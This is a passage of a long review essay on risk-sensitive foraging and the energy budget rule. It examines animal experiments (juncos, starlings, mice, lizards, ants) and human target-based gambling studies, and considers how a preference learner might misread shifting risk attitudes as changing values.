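All of these models assume a constant environment. *Risk Attitudes in a Changing Environment*, by Mallpress, Fawcett and colleagues, lets it vary. In each period a forager's reserves change by −8, −2, +2 or +8 units, depending on whether conditions are very bad, moderately bad, moderately good or very good. In the main example, conditions have an 85% chance of staying the same and a 5% chance of changing to each of the other three. The forager starves if its reserves reach zero and reproduces when they reach an upper threshold. It is then offered a single gamble with the same average as its current gain or loss. In very good conditions, for instance, it can swap a sure 8 units for a 26.7% chance of 30.

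A forager with intermediate reserves should be risk-averse when conditions are very good, because it will probably reach the upper threshold without taking chances. It should be risk-prone when conditions are very bad, because it will probably starve unless it gets lucky. In moderately good conditions, a change is twice as likely to be for the worse as for the better, so the forager should be risk-prone and hurry to reproduce while it can. In moderately bad conditions, a change is twice as likely to be for the better, so the forager should be risk-averse, since it can survive small losses while it waits for conditions to improve.

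This matches the fourfold pattern that psychologists have found in people, who tend to gamble when gains are unlikely or losses are likely, and to play safe when gains are likely or losses are unlikely. Houston and Rosenström consider it a mistake to derive human risk attitudes from the energy budget rule itself, as others had tried to do. Mallpress and colleagues describe the preferences that the new derivation yields as relatively weak. The pattern disappears if conditions change almost at random, and the gamble hardly matters if they almost never change. The pattern also depends on which other conditions are possible. A forager losing 8 units per period should gamble if that is the worst possible condition, but play safe if a loss of 9 is possible.

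In this model, two foragers with identical reserves should sometimes choose differently, because the recent change in a forager's reserves indicates what conditions to expect. One that has fallen from 58 units to 50 in very bad conditions should gamble, and one that has risen from 42 to 50 in very good conditions should not. Similarly, a seller with the same gap and the same number of appointments left may have reason to choose differently in a collapsing market than in a recovering one, so a complete description of the state has to include the outlook as well as the gap and the time. Anyone who adds the outlook to the fixed-values explanation needs separate evidence that conditions persist and that the seller had reason to know they do.

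Mallpress and colleagues suggest that people in experiments rely on fairly automatic tendencies to accept or refuse gambles, rather than working any of this out. Natural selection would have shaped these tendencies for a world in which good and bad spells last. If they are right, a run of bad luck could make long shots more appealing to the seller even when it does not help predict the next appointment.

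## Checking the prediction against animal experiments

The first and best evidence for the energy budget rule came from small birds. In 1980 Thomas Caraco and two colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, a North American songbird, one dish with a fixed number of seeds and another whose number varied around the same average. The same individuals preferred the fixed dish when they could expect to eat enough for the day, and the variable dish when they could not. The researchers also used the choices to estimate how much the birds valued different numbers of seeds. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021) reports that the resulting utility curve flattened out for well-supplied birds and grew steeper for birds running short. A preference learner that saw the two curves, but not how much the birds had eaten, would conclude that the juncos' values had changed.

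### The juncos' seed budget

*Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981), a follow-up on a related species, gives enough detail to check the arithmetic. Caraco kept four birds in separate aviaries at 10°C with ten hours of light a day. A 19-gram junco needed 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight and ate 163 of them in the first 90 minutes. Caraco then took the food away, so the bird still needed 602 seeds before the lights went out. He varied the length of the fast and the rate of feeding afterwards so that the birds were on course for a surplus, a rough balance or a shortage.

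| Condition | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Seeds expected by lights-out (602 needed) | Tests favouring the constant dish | No clear preference | Tests favouring the variable dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balance | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Shortage | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

In a typical test, one dish always held two seeds and the other held none or four with equal probability. The bird first made 24 visits with one dish available at a time, to learn what each held, and then chose freely 25 times. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of the same dish as a preference. In this test, the three birds with a surplus took the sure two seeds on 84 to 88 per cent of trials, and the three with a shortage took them on 12 to 18 per cent. But only two birds went through both conditions, and both had the surplus first.

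A later experiment changed the birds' energy needs instead of their food. Bateson (2002), in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, calls it the clearest demonstration of the effect. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between a guaranteed three seeds and an even chance of none or six. They preferred the guaranteed seeds at 19°C, when three per trial were enough to maintain their weight, but switched to the risky option at 1°C, when three were not enough.

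Caraco's seed counts are hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation of these results. A bird in the shortage condition could expect 270 seeds by lights-out. The variable dish never held more than twice the constant amount, so a bird that won every gamble would have reached 540 and still missed the 602-seed requirement. In the surplus condition, a bird that took even the most variable dish every time had less than one chance in 100,000 of ending the day short. If 602 was the true requirement, the choice of dish hardly affected whether a bird met it in either condition, yet the preferences were strong.

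This result may be compatible with an unchanged final utility. A junco can burn fat overnight, so it may survive on less food than it needs to maintain its weight, and it may not expect a bad afternoon to stay bad. But the same result would appear if hunger made variable food more attractive, whether or not a gamble could help. So even a nearly perfect switch is only weak evidence that final utility stayed the same.

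### Ten studies out of thirty-five

In 2013, Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed 35 later studies in which researchers had manipulated animals' energy budgets and offered them variable amounts of food. Houston and Rosenström report that only 10 of the 35 found the predicted switch.

The count gives each study equal weight, whether it tested four birds or forty. It also records whether a switch appeared but not how large it was. Lim and colleagues object that this treats a weak response the same as a contrary one. They prefer a 2000 reanalysis by Sharoni Shafir, which measured the strength of each preference in mostly older experiments. Shafir found that the direction of preference agreed with the budget rule, while its strength depended on how large the variation was relative to the average reward.

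Ten successes are also more than chance would produce. If energy budgets had no effect, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would be significant in the predicted direction in about one study in 40. A reversal is easier to publish than a null result, which probably inflates the count somewhat, but it seems unlikely that all ten are flukes. The count supports a real effect that appears in some conditions but can't be relied on in new ones.

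The main rival prediction, that animals avoid variable amounts whatever their budget, did no better. Lim and colleagues report that 8 of the same 35 studies found consistent risk aversion, 11 found some and 16 found none.

### Starlings, mice, rats and lizards

Starlings have fit the prediction especially poorly. In the experiment reported in *Energy budgets and risk-sensitive foraging in starlings* (Abreu and Kacelnik, 1999), one option always gave 5 units of food, and the other gave 2 units with probability two-thirds and 11 units with probability one-third. In one treatment, the birds ate as much per day as they would have chosen to. In the other, the researchers rationed their food so that they steadily lost weight, though never below 80 per cent of their free-feeding weight. The starlings preferred the fixed option in both treatments.

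Bateson mentions another failed attempt to change starlings' preferences through their food intake. She also mentions an observation that supports the prediction, that birds that used the food hopper less efficiently, and so got smaller rewards, were more risk-prone. That is only a correlation, and a later correlation goes against the prediction. In *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*, Andrews, Nettle and colleagues (2018) gave birds hundreds of choices between two pellets and a gamble on one or four. The starlings that gained more weight during the experiment gambled more. They had evidently learned what the options offered, because when the researchers halved one of the rewards for a dozen of the birds, those birds could tell which option had become worse.

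Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011), in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, found the opposite of the prediction in mice. They trained six mice to press one lever for a sure 0.01 ml of sugar solution or another for a one-in-eight chance of 0.08 ml. With free access to food and water, the mice used the levers equally. After the researchers restricted the animals' water, and later their food, the mice preferred the safe lever. This preference was strongest at the start of each hour-long session and disappeared after about 40 minutes, as the mice filled up. Leblond and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the budget rule, provided that "deprived" means the same as "on a negative budget".

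A deprived mouse is hungry, but it is on a negative budget only if it can expect to end up with too little, and these mice got chow an hour after each session. The mice also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so they had more practice by the time they were hungry. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful about using hunger as a stand-in for the gap. It may even fit a different model with fixed values, in which low reserves favour the steady option because a long run without food is itself dangerous. McNamara and Houston showed this for animals that can starve at any time. Leblond and colleagues compare the hungry mouse to someone in a fast-leaking boat who has to keep bailing with a cup because there is no time to fill a bucket.

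Two studies from 2025 found shifts in the predicted direction, though neither is a clean test. Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, let four rats move between two arenas where food arrived more slowly the longer they stayed. The risky arena delivered food half as often as the standard one but gave two pellets at a time. In some sessions the rats waited 5 seconds in a corridor between arenas, and in others 30 seconds, which cut their average earnings from 70 pellets to 61. The rats spent less time in the risky arena than in the standard one when the wait was short, but the same time in both when it was long. This shift is in the direction the budget rule predicts, although it was too small to make the rats prefer the risky arena. Garcia and Wikenheiser call the result contrary to the rule. The rats also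 got extra chow each day to keep their weight stable, so it is doubtful that they were ever on a negative budget.

*Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard* (Banerjee and Thaker, 2025) reports an experiment on 46 wild-caught rock agamas from southern India. Each lizard could choose between a constant dish, which held two mealworms, and a variable dish, which held none or four. Lizards fed every day picked the constant dish 9.9 times on average and the variable dish 7.3 times. Lizards fed only every third day picked the constant dish 7.5 times and the variable dish 10 times. This is the full reversal, but it is mild, since each group took its preferred dish in only about 57 per cent of its choices. The experiment also compared different lizards, so it does not show any individual switching. The two groups did not differ in how much weight they gained or lost, so it is unclear whether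 the hungrier group was running short of food.

An animal's experience before the test may also affect its choices. In *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions*, Bacon, Hurly and Healy (2010) fed wild rufous hummingbirds weak or strong sugar solution for several days before and during the test. Birds on the weak solution chose the variable option more, and those on the strong solution chose the constant one more. Bacon and colleagues think that the days before the test contributed to the effect. If so, two experiments with the same budget on the day of testing could produce different results because the animals had lived differently the week before, and few records of animal or human behaviour go back that far.

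### Risk attitude as a by-product of perception

According to other explanations, an animal's attitude to variable food is a side effect of how it perceives, remembers or learns about rewards, not a strategy for dealing with risk. The most exact of these is scalar utility theory, which Kacelnik and others built on Weber's law, the principle that the larger a quantity is, the more it must change before anyone notices.

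In the theory, an animal remembers an amount of food, x, with an error whose standard deviation is a fixed fraction, γ, of x. If γ = 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.9 for 3 units of food and 2.1 for 7 units. The animal's memory of a variable option is a mixture of its memories of the possible outcomes. To choose, it draws one memory at random for each option and takes the option with the larger remembered amount.

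Suppose the constant option gives 5 units and the variable one gives 3 or 7 with equal probability. A memory of 5 beats a memory of 3 about 87 per cent of the time. It beats a memory of 7 about 22 per cent of the time, which is more often than a memory of 3 beats a memory of 5, because large amounts leave vaguer memories. The average is 55 per cent, so the animal slightly prefers the constant option. In general, if the two outcomes lie a distance d below and above the constant amount, the chance of choosing the constant option is

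½ + ½[Φ(d/s₁) − Φ(d/s₂)],

where s₁ = γ√(x² + (x − d)²), s₂ = γ√(x² + (x + d)²), and Φ is again the normal probability. Since s₂ is always larger than s₁, the answer is always above a half. No value of γ makes the animal risk-prone, and nothing in the formula depends on hunger.

The same reasoning predicts the opposite preference for delays, because a shorter remembered delay is better, and here the evidence fits the theory well. In an experiment by Bateson and Kacelnik, birds preferred an even chance of waiting 2.5 or 60.5 seconds to a certain wait of 20 seconds, although the gamble's average wait was longer. Animals of many species prefer variable delays to fixed ones, and the budget rule does not obviously explain why they treat delays and amounts so differently.

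Scalar utility theory fits experiments on amounts poorly. It cannot produce a preference for an even gamble over a sure amount equal to the gamble's average, yet Houston and Rosenström list 15 studies, covering eight species from pigeons to gorillas and humans, in which subjects showed that preference. Published estimates of γ run from 0.16 to 0.6, and across that range the formula predicts that a bird will take two sure seeds over a gamble on none or four between 50 and 59 per cent of the time. Caraco's juncos took the sure seeds more than 80 per cent of the time with a surplus and less than 20 per cent with a shortage. The theory also predicts more randomness than James Mazur found in a test with pigeons. His birds rarely picked the worse of two variable delays, while Houston and Rosenström calculate that the theory would have them pick it a quarter of the time.

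Some later versions drop the random draw and compare the options by the most common value in memory. The sharper memory of 3 has a taller peak than the blurred memory of 7, so the variable option counts as 3 and always loses to 5. Lim and colleagues find this arbitrary, since an animal that compared averages would be indifferent and one that compared maximums would be risk-prone. They also expect natural selection to select against an animal that judged by the peak, because it would mistakenly take a sure 5 over an even chance of 4 or 8, which averages 6.

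Ants seem to make that mistake. De Agrò and colleagues trained individual garden ants to associate one scent with a constant sugar solution and another with a solution that alternated between weak and strong, then let each ant choose between the scents. If ants perceive strength on a logarithmic scale, which the researchers link to Weber's law, the alternating solution is worth the geometric mean of its two strengths (the square root of their product), which is always lower than the ordinary average.

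| Constant solution (moles per litre) | Alternating solution | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Estimated share choosing the constant scent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 91% |
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 79% |
| 0.30 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 54% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 or 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 or 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 18% |

The ants preferred the constant solution even when the alternating one was almost 50% stronger on average, and they were close to indifferent when the two had the same geometric mean. This is good evidence that something like a logarithmic scale guides the choice, at least in ants, whose colonies pool what many workers bring home. It doesn't show whether the scale is in how ants perceive sugar or in how they value it, because an ant that perceived sugar accurately but valued each extra unit less would choose in the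 same way.

### Risk attitude as a by-product of learning

Kacelnik and colleagues also argued that the way animals learn should make them risk-averse. A reward twice as large strengthens a habit by less than twice as much. If the strength of a habit is the average of these effects, then by Jensen's inequality, the habit of choosing an option that gives 0 or 2 equally often ends up weaker than the habit of choosing one that always gives 1.

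Houston and Rosenström accept the inequality but dispute the averaging. Natural selection averages over animals, because it depends on how many survive, but an animal's memory need not average over its meals. Most learners give more weight to recent rewards. After a long run of zeros followed by a long run of twos, such an animal values the option at nearly 2. If the order is reversed, it values the option at nearly 0, although the average is 1 in both cases. The animal can therefore look risk-prone or risk-averse depending on the sequence. Houston and Rosenström raise a similar objection to arguments that derive risk aversion directly from Weber's law by averaging perceived amounts.

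Learning can produce risk aversion without any curve. Suppose a bird starts by valuing both options at 1 and, after each visit, moves its estimate for that option halfway towards the latest payoff. Its estimate for the variable option stays below 2 however many times that option pays 2, so the first zero cuts the estimate to less than 1. The bird then switches to the sure option, which always pays 1, and misses any later payoffs of 2 that could raise its estimate again. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that sat on a hot stove and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Caraco's forced visits guard against this effect, but animals in the wild and people choosing their own clients aren't made to return to options they have abandoned.

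Bateson describes another by-product, which depends on how animals compute rates. If each visit takes 3 seconds plus 1 second per seed eaten, three seeds come at 0.5 seeds per second. An even chance of none or six also yields 0.5 in the long run, but an animal that works out the rate for each visit and averages the results gets (0 + 0.67)/2, or about 0.33, so it will prefer the constant option whatever its reserves. Abreu and Kacelnik suggest this, along with Weber's law, as an explanation for their starlings' choices.

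### What animals do after a loss

These accounts differ most clearly from the budget rule in the order of choices they predict. The bird in the hot stove example stays with the variable option while it wins and leaves after a loss. Real animals often do something similar. Houston and Rosenström cite studies in which rats were very likely to repeat a risky choice after a win, and others that found the full win–stay, lose–shift pattern in monkeys and people. In a task where apes gambled over the kind of food they would get, bonobos showed the pattern but chimpanzees didn't.

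Under the budget rule, a forager that is behind should keep gambling after a loss, so only the lose–shift half conflicts with the rule. Based on this evidence, Houston and Rosenström think the data are a bigger problem for the rule than theoretical criticism is.

The rats' lose–shift habit conflicts with the rule less directly than it seems to, because a rat with no deadline and no clear requirement is outside the rule's conditions. The habit shows how rats ordinarily choose, but it doesn't show what they would do with an hour left and a shortfall to make up. The clearest test would sort each animal's choices by its expected shortfall at the time and look only at losses that came when it was behind. Caraco's data can't provide this test. Successive choices in that experiment were statistically independent, which rules out a strong lose–shift habit, but the birds were so far from their requirement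 that they should have kept gambling whether they won or lost.

### Defending the rule without making it untestable

Lim and colleagues point out that the failures tend to involve larger species, which can survive a day without food. This is a reasonable defence of the rule, and it fits the 3.5-gram hummingbirds. But laboratory mice, which are not much heavier than juncos, did the opposite of what the rule predicts, and lizards followed the rule even though they are cold-blooded and need far less food for their size.

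The second defence is that selection is weak when an animal is far from the threshold, so any attitude to risk may persist there. Judging by the seed counts, though, Caraco's birds were about as far from the threshold as they could be in both the surplus and the shortage conditions. If we discount the results from the mice and the starlings for this reason, we must also discount Caraco's, which are the rule's best-known success.

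Perhaps the most serious defence of the prediction is that the laboratory may be a poor place to test it. Houston and Rosenström note that the "predicted switch" experimenters look for may not be what a model of the animal's natural environment would predict. Caraco reports a reviewer's suggestion that juncos facing a sudden shortage in a good environment may behave differently from animals whose environment is always poor, which might do better to save energy and stay cautious. Rhesus macaques have repeatedly gambled in laboratory tasks, but they were risk-averse when they foraged in a large enclosure. Experimenters also usually decide how much an animal has eaten by the end of the day. In Garcia and Wikenheiser's study, for example, rats received less extra chow when they had earned more in the task.

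Researchers can turn all of these defences into predictions by stating them in advance. A researcher who believes the argument from size can rank species by how long they survive without food and predict a larger switch in those that starve soonest. One who believes the argument from weak selection can calculate the chance of survival under each option before the experiment and predict stronger preferences where more is at stake. The junco experiment with temperature is an example of a better laboratory test, because cold is a danger wild juncos face.

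The rule becomes untestable when its defenders choose among these arguments after seeing the result. Lim and colleagues come close to doing this. They explain gambling by well-fed animals with a second threshold for reproduction, and caution in hungry animals with the danger of starving before dusk. Either explanation may well be true of a given species, but if both are available, and weak selection can explain indifference, no pattern of choices would count against the theory. Kacelnik and El Mouden also argue, and Houston and Rosenström agree, that the more realistic models yield few testable predictions because they are so complex and so hard to put numbers into. A second threshold does make a distinctive prediction, that animals will prefer moderate variation, and Hurly and Oseen found this preference in rufous hummingbirds in 1999. Confirming a prediction like this supports the theory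 much more than adding a threshold to explain a failed test.

The budget rule is a poor default for modelling an unfamiliar animal. It has failed in more than two-thirds of the studies designed to test it, and scalar utility theory is no safer as a replacement. A better model lets risk attitude depend on reserves and time left, and estimates the direction of the effect from the animal's choices. A strong expectation of a switch makes sense only when the animal faces a real cut-off, has had a chance to learn the odds, and could reach the reserves it needs by gambling. Hard-coding the rule would also distort inferences about values. Abreu and Kacelnik's starlings kept choosing the fixed option as they lost weight, and a program that took the switch as the mark of unchanged preferences would infer that hunger had changed their preferences in favour of safety.

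## Checking the prediction in people with a target and few choices left

Experiments on hungry birds leave it uncertain how much food the bird needs and how long it has to find it. With human volunteers, an experimenter can set both through the rules for payment. Pietras and Hackenberg (2001), in *Risk-Sensitive Choice in Humans as a Function of an Earnings Budget*, gave three adults repeated choices between a fixed and a variable number of points. The points were worth money only if the total for a block of trials met a requirement. When the requirement was low, someone who always took the fixed option was certain to meet it. When it was high, always taking the fixed option fell short, but taking the variable option sometimes met it. The volunteers generally chose the fixed option under low requirements and the variable option under high ones, and they chose the variable option most often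 when the requirement was strictest.

A follow-up experiment varied time instead of points. In *Human Risky Choice Under Temporal Constraints* (2003), Pietras, Locey and Hackenberg had four adults choose between trials of fixed length and trials whose length varied around the same average. Their points counted only if they finished five trials within a time limit. They strongly preferred the fixed trials when the limit was generous and the variable ones when it was tight. Animals usually prefer variable delays, but these four people had no such consistent preference, at least when waiting for points rather than food.

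In both experiments, the order of choices within a block also often matched the backward-induction solution. The volunteers were therefore responding to the requirement, their earnings or time so far, and the number of trials left.

Seven people is a very small sample, but this kind of experiment follows each person through both easy and hard requirements, so it can show who switches. A comparison of two groups would hide this. If half of a group switches completely and the other half ignores the target, the average looks like a mild shift in everybody. However, seven people are too few to show how common switching is. Even if a third of all people never switched, seven people picked at random would all be switchers about 6 per cent of the time.

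Some people may not switch. *Sex differences in risk sensitivity under positive and negative budgets* (2007) reports that men played safe when they were ahead of a points budget and gambled when they were behind, whereas women played safe even when behind. In a master's thesis with a similar task, *Are Humans Risk-Sensitive Foragers?* (2002), Deditius-Island found that men chose differently when winning than when losing, while women had no clear preference in either case. But the volunteers in the thesis didn't know how many points they needed, and they believed they were playing against someone online. People who don't know the target can't work out whether safe choices will reach it, so their failure to switch in that game is weak evidence about what they value.

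### Five choices with everything on the screen

In *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, Jarecki and Rieskamp (2020) removed that uncertainty by showing the target, the running total and a trial counter throughout. They recruited 60 people online and kept the data from 59. Each person played 63 blocks. In each block, they started with zero points and chose five times between the same two gambles, one of which was more variable. At the end, the computer drew five blocks at random and paid for those in which the player had reached the target.

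The players took the riskier gamble 29 per cent of the time when the target was 20 points, 17 per cent when it was 24, and 75 per cent when it was 40, the highest target in the experiment.

These figures exaggerate the effect of the target, because the average payoffs changed along with it. Only three of the nine pairs of gambles had equal averages. At the target of 20, the safer gamble averaged 3.8 points and the riskier one 1.6. At the target of 40, the riskier gamble had the higher average, 8.0 points against 6.8. A player who ignored the target and chose the higher average would also have taken the riskier gamble more often at 40.

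Jarecki and Rieskamp dealt with this in a regression. For every position a player reached, they calculated how much the riskier gamble raised or lowered the chance of reaching the target, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. This advantage strongly predicted people's choices even after allowing for the difference in average payoff. A rough calculation from the coefficients suggests that the averages account for a little under half of the rise to 75 per cent, which still leaves a large response to the target.

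Leaving aside positions where the two gambles were equally good, players chose the better gamble for reaching the target about 75 per cent of the time. That is only slightly better than the 70 per cent that Jarecki and Rieskamp give for a player who simply maximised average payoff. The way players' accuracy varied is better evidence for the prediction. When both gambles helped equally, players chose each about half the time. The more one gamble improved their chances over the other, the more reliably they took it. They also took longest to decide when the two were nearly equal. Lim and colleagues' gradual version of the budget rule predicts the same pattern in animals.

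People were no more consistent on the fifth and last choice in a block than on earlier ones, which fits less well with the idea that they were planning ahead. The last choice is the easiest because there is nothing left to plan for, so it should have been the most accurate if people's mistakes had come mainly from the difficulty of looking several steps ahead.

### A rule of thumb that imitates planning

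The players may not have been looking ahead. Jarecki and Rieskamp tested a simpler account based on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People are usually risk-averse about gains and risk-prone about losses, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In the theory, people can also give too much or too little weight to some probabilities.

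In Jarecki and Rieskamp's dynamic prospect theory, the reference point moves after every choice. It equals the gap divided by the number of choices left, or the average amount each remaining choice has to bring in. An outcome x points above the reference point has value x^α, and one x points below it has value −λx^β. The exponents α and β set how quickly extra points lose their effect, and λ sets how much more heavily shortfalls count.

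An example from their paper shows how well this can work. A player needs 14 points from two choices. The safer gamble pays 7 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise 4. The riskier one pays 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 1. Both average 6.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose α and β are both ½, λ is 2, and the player weights outcomes by their stated probabilities. The reference point at the start is 14/2 = 7. Relative to that, the safer gamble gives either 0 or −3, for a score of 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 2√3 = −0.69. The riskier gamble gives +3 or −6, for a score of 0.6√3 − 0.4 × 2√6 = −0.92, so the player takes the safer one.

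| Choices left | Gap | Reference point | Score, safer gamble | Score, riskier gamble | Chance of reaching the target, safer v. riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 7 | −0.69 | −0.92 | 76% v. 60% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.08 | 100% v. 60% |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | −0.69 | −0.92 | 80% v. 60% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −3.75 | −2.40 | 0% v. 60% |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | −5.12 | −4.85 | 0% v. 0% |

Wherever the choice affects the chance of success, the rule picks the same gamble as a player who has worked everything out in advance. Applying it takes only a division and a comparison. So a person can switch between safe and risky choices as the gap and the number of choices left change, without planning ahead or changing what they want from the game.

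A preference learner could easily misinterpret such a person's choices. If it assumes that the player values the points themselves, 7 points will seem to be worth something when the gap is 4, nothing when the gap is 7, and less than nothing when the gap is 10. It would infer a utility curve that moves with every choice, although the player wants only to reach the target.

The case in the last row of the table also makes a change of taste harder to detect. With 13 points missing and one choice left, neither gamble can reach the target, but the rule of thumb still favours the riskier one. A seller who keeps chasing long shots after the bonus has become impossible may therefore be following a habit that usually works rather than enjoying the risk. Jarecki and Rieskamp found that people chose about evenly when neither gamble had an advantage, but this doesn't settle whether players favour the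 riskier gamble when the target is out of reach. Those positions include some where the target was already guaranteed and others where it was impossible. A player who took the riskier gamble only when the target was impossible could still have chosen each gamble about half the time overall.

Jarecki and Rieskamp compared the two accounts by estimating each person's parameters from the 63 blocks and using them to predict 32 separate choices. In each of these, the player saw a position in the middle of a block and made a single decision. Dynamic prospect theory gave the best predictions for 37 people, the optimal model for 11, and random choice for the remaining 11.

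This result calls for caution because the 32 choices were hypothetical and unpaid, and the players never saw the outcomes. Only 56 per cent of the choices were optimal. In the paid blocks, the optimal model fitted slightly better once Jarecki and Rieskamp accounted for its having one adjustable parameter while dynamic prospect theory has six. They suggest that people struggle to work out the best choice when a position is only described to them, and get closer to it when they have reached that position through play. Neither model was clearly better overall, and dynamic prospect theory did not consistently match the average pattern of choices, so a different rule of thumb may describe people better.

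Jarecki and Rieskamp also argue that full planning is too demanding to be plausible, but they overstate the difficulty. They count more than four billion end points for five choices. Each choice is between two gambles with two outcomes each, so it has four possible results, and five choices have 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sequences. Many of these end on the same total. Nobody checks a thousand sequences in a second or two, but an experienced player might well learn which totals are good to have.

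Other experiments point to similar shortcuts. Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014), in *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition*, found that people quickly changed how they used probabilities as their resources, goals and remaining opportunities changed. Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Foraging in a non-foraging task*, found that players with eight choices to reach a target took more risks as the gap to the target divided by the number of choices left increased. This ratio is also the reference point in dynamic prospect theory.

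In *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making*, Korn and Bach (2018) found evidence that players used both a shortcut and planning. The players had to survive five "days" in a virtual forest. Each day they could wait and lose one energy point, or forage and either gain up to four points or lose two. The weather changed at random between two types, each with its own odds of successful foraging. Players earned money only if they still had energy after the fifth day.

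In two samples, of 28 and 21 people, the chance of success on that day was the best single predictor of whether someone foraged, better than all the other simple rules, including win–stay, lose–shift. Relying on that chance alone is a cruder shortcut than dynamic prospect theory because it leaves out energy and the days left. A player with one energy point will certainly starve by waiting and should forage even with a one-in-ten chance of success, but the shortcut gives the same answer for a player with five.

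In the larger sample, the optimal five-day plan explained more of the remaining variation than any other candidate. People also took longer to decide when the plan and the shortcut disagreed, as expected if they were using both. A learner that assumes perfect planning would wrongly attribute the shortcut's influence on these players' choices to their preferences.

### A threshold that exists only in the story

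All of these experiments paid people for reaching a target. In an earlier study, *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making* (2015), Korn and Bach asked whether people would avoid a threshold that the payment rules did not treat specially. On each trial, 22 volunteers had one or two energy points and chose between two places to forage for up to three days. They lost a point a day, and if they reached zero they starved and won nothing from that trial. Otherwise their winnings depended on how many points they had at the end. A casino version showed the same final outcomes and probabilities as sectors of a wheel, with no mention of food.

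Suppose a player has 2 points and three days to go, with a 40 per cent chance each day of finding 3 points. The player starves if the first two days both fail, which happens 36 per cent of the time. On average, the player finishes with about 2.5 points. Someone who wants only to maximise average points needs only this average, because it already includes the trials that end in starvation.

The volunteers' choices depended on the average outcome and, separately, on the chance of starvation. This held in the casino as well as the forest. Models that included the chance of ending with nothing fit the choices better than models based on the variance of the outcomes or on distorted probabilities, but they were the best fit for only half of the individuals.

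This result is compatible with fixed values, because a final utility that drops sharply at zero would produce the same choices. Korn and Bach acknowledge this but see no advantage in describing it that way. But for the same amounts of money, the volunteers gave more weight to starvation in the forest version than to the equivalent outcome in the casino version. A fixed utility for money cannot explain this difference. The forest story may have made people care more about avoiding zero, or just made zero more noticeable, as in Dietrich and List's account of changes in salience. Everyone played the casino version first, so practice or fatigue may also have contributed.

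For a preference learner, this means the official target may not be the only one that matters. The seller's contract sets a bonus, but the seller may also dread finishing a week with no sales, and take or avoid risks because of that.

### When people must keep what they have

*Keep your budget together!* (Wyszynski and Diederich, 2022) reports the clearest failure of the prediction in a task with a stated requirement. Its 43 volunteers began each block with 5,600 points. On each of 104 trials, the computer put between 19 and 81 of these points at risk. The player could accept losing a known share of them or gamble on losing either all or none, with the same loss on average. In some blocks, players earned nothing if they finished with fewer than 2,800 points, and in others the minimum was 3,600. They had one or three seconds for each choice.

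The players gambled on 58.1 per cent of trials when there was no minimum, 59.9 per cent when it was 2,800 and 62.6 per cent when it was 3,600. Wyszynski and Diederich take this as support for the idea that need makes people take more risk.

The arithmetic of the task suggests a less favourable reading. A player who took the known loss on every ordinary trial would have lost 2,400 points and finished with nearly 3,200. That is enough for a minimum of 2,800, so players with unchanged values should have become more cautious than they were without a minimum. Instead, the volunteers gambled slightly more, and missed the minimum in 10.5 per cent of blocks. The minimum of 3,600 was almost impossible to meet. Even a player who always gambled would have had about a 4 per cent chance, and the volunteers missed it in 98.8 per cent of blocks. Gambling was the right choice there, but it improved the chance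 of meeting the minimum very little.

Changing the wording affected gambling much more than the minimum did. People gambled 55.0 per cent of the time when the screen showed the sure option as points they would keep, and 65.5 per cent when it showed the same option as points they would lose. The blocks without a minimum always came first, so the small increase in gambling with a minimum may be due to practice.

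People also didn't change their behaviour much during a block. Wyszynski and Diederich compared choices before and after the halfway point to the threshold and found a difference in only about one person in six. They found much the same when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people collected points instead of protecting them.

The volunteers could see their budget and the minimum, but to know how many trials they had left, they would have had to count them, up to 104. Jarecki and Rieskamp's players could read the number off the screen, and it never exceeded five. People who don't know how many choices are left can't plan ahead or work out how much they need to gain per choice, so the absence of a shift may reflect missing information rather than different values. A learner should therefore record what the person could see as well as the true gap and time remaining. For example,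 a seller who has lost track of the date may gamble too early or too late even though their preferences haven't changed.

### Shifts without any target

People's willingness to gamble also changes even when nobody has set them a target. In two online experiments, Mochizuki and colleagues had people choose between a sure 10 points and a gamble with stated odds. Most of the gambles were poor in some stretches and good in others, but the players were not told this. Some gambles appeared in every stretch, so choices about the same gamble could be compared directly.

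People accepted the same gambles more often in a poor stretch than in a rich one. Earlier stretches also affected how much they gambled. In the first experiment, those who started with the poor stretch gambled more overall than those who started with the rich one. In the second, people went through an intermediate stretch, then a poor or rich one, then another intermediate one. Those who had the rich stretch reduced their gambling more, although the two groups' rates in the final stretch did not differ significantly.

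Mochizuki and colleagues explain this by the logic of foraging, in which an animal in a poor environment has more reason to take risks. They take the results as a sign that people act to maximise long-term fitness. The results seem to support that theory less well than they suggest. If people were pursuing a private target, the points they had already earned should have affected their choices. In simulations, Mochizuki and colleagues could reproduce the shifts without using accumulated earnings, but not without using the quality of the current and earlier stretches. A simple contrast effect fits at least as well, since a 50 per cent chance would look attractive after a series of 40 per cent chances and disappointing after a series of 60 per cent chances. They mention this effect, but treat it as the feeling that accompanies the evolutionary explanation.

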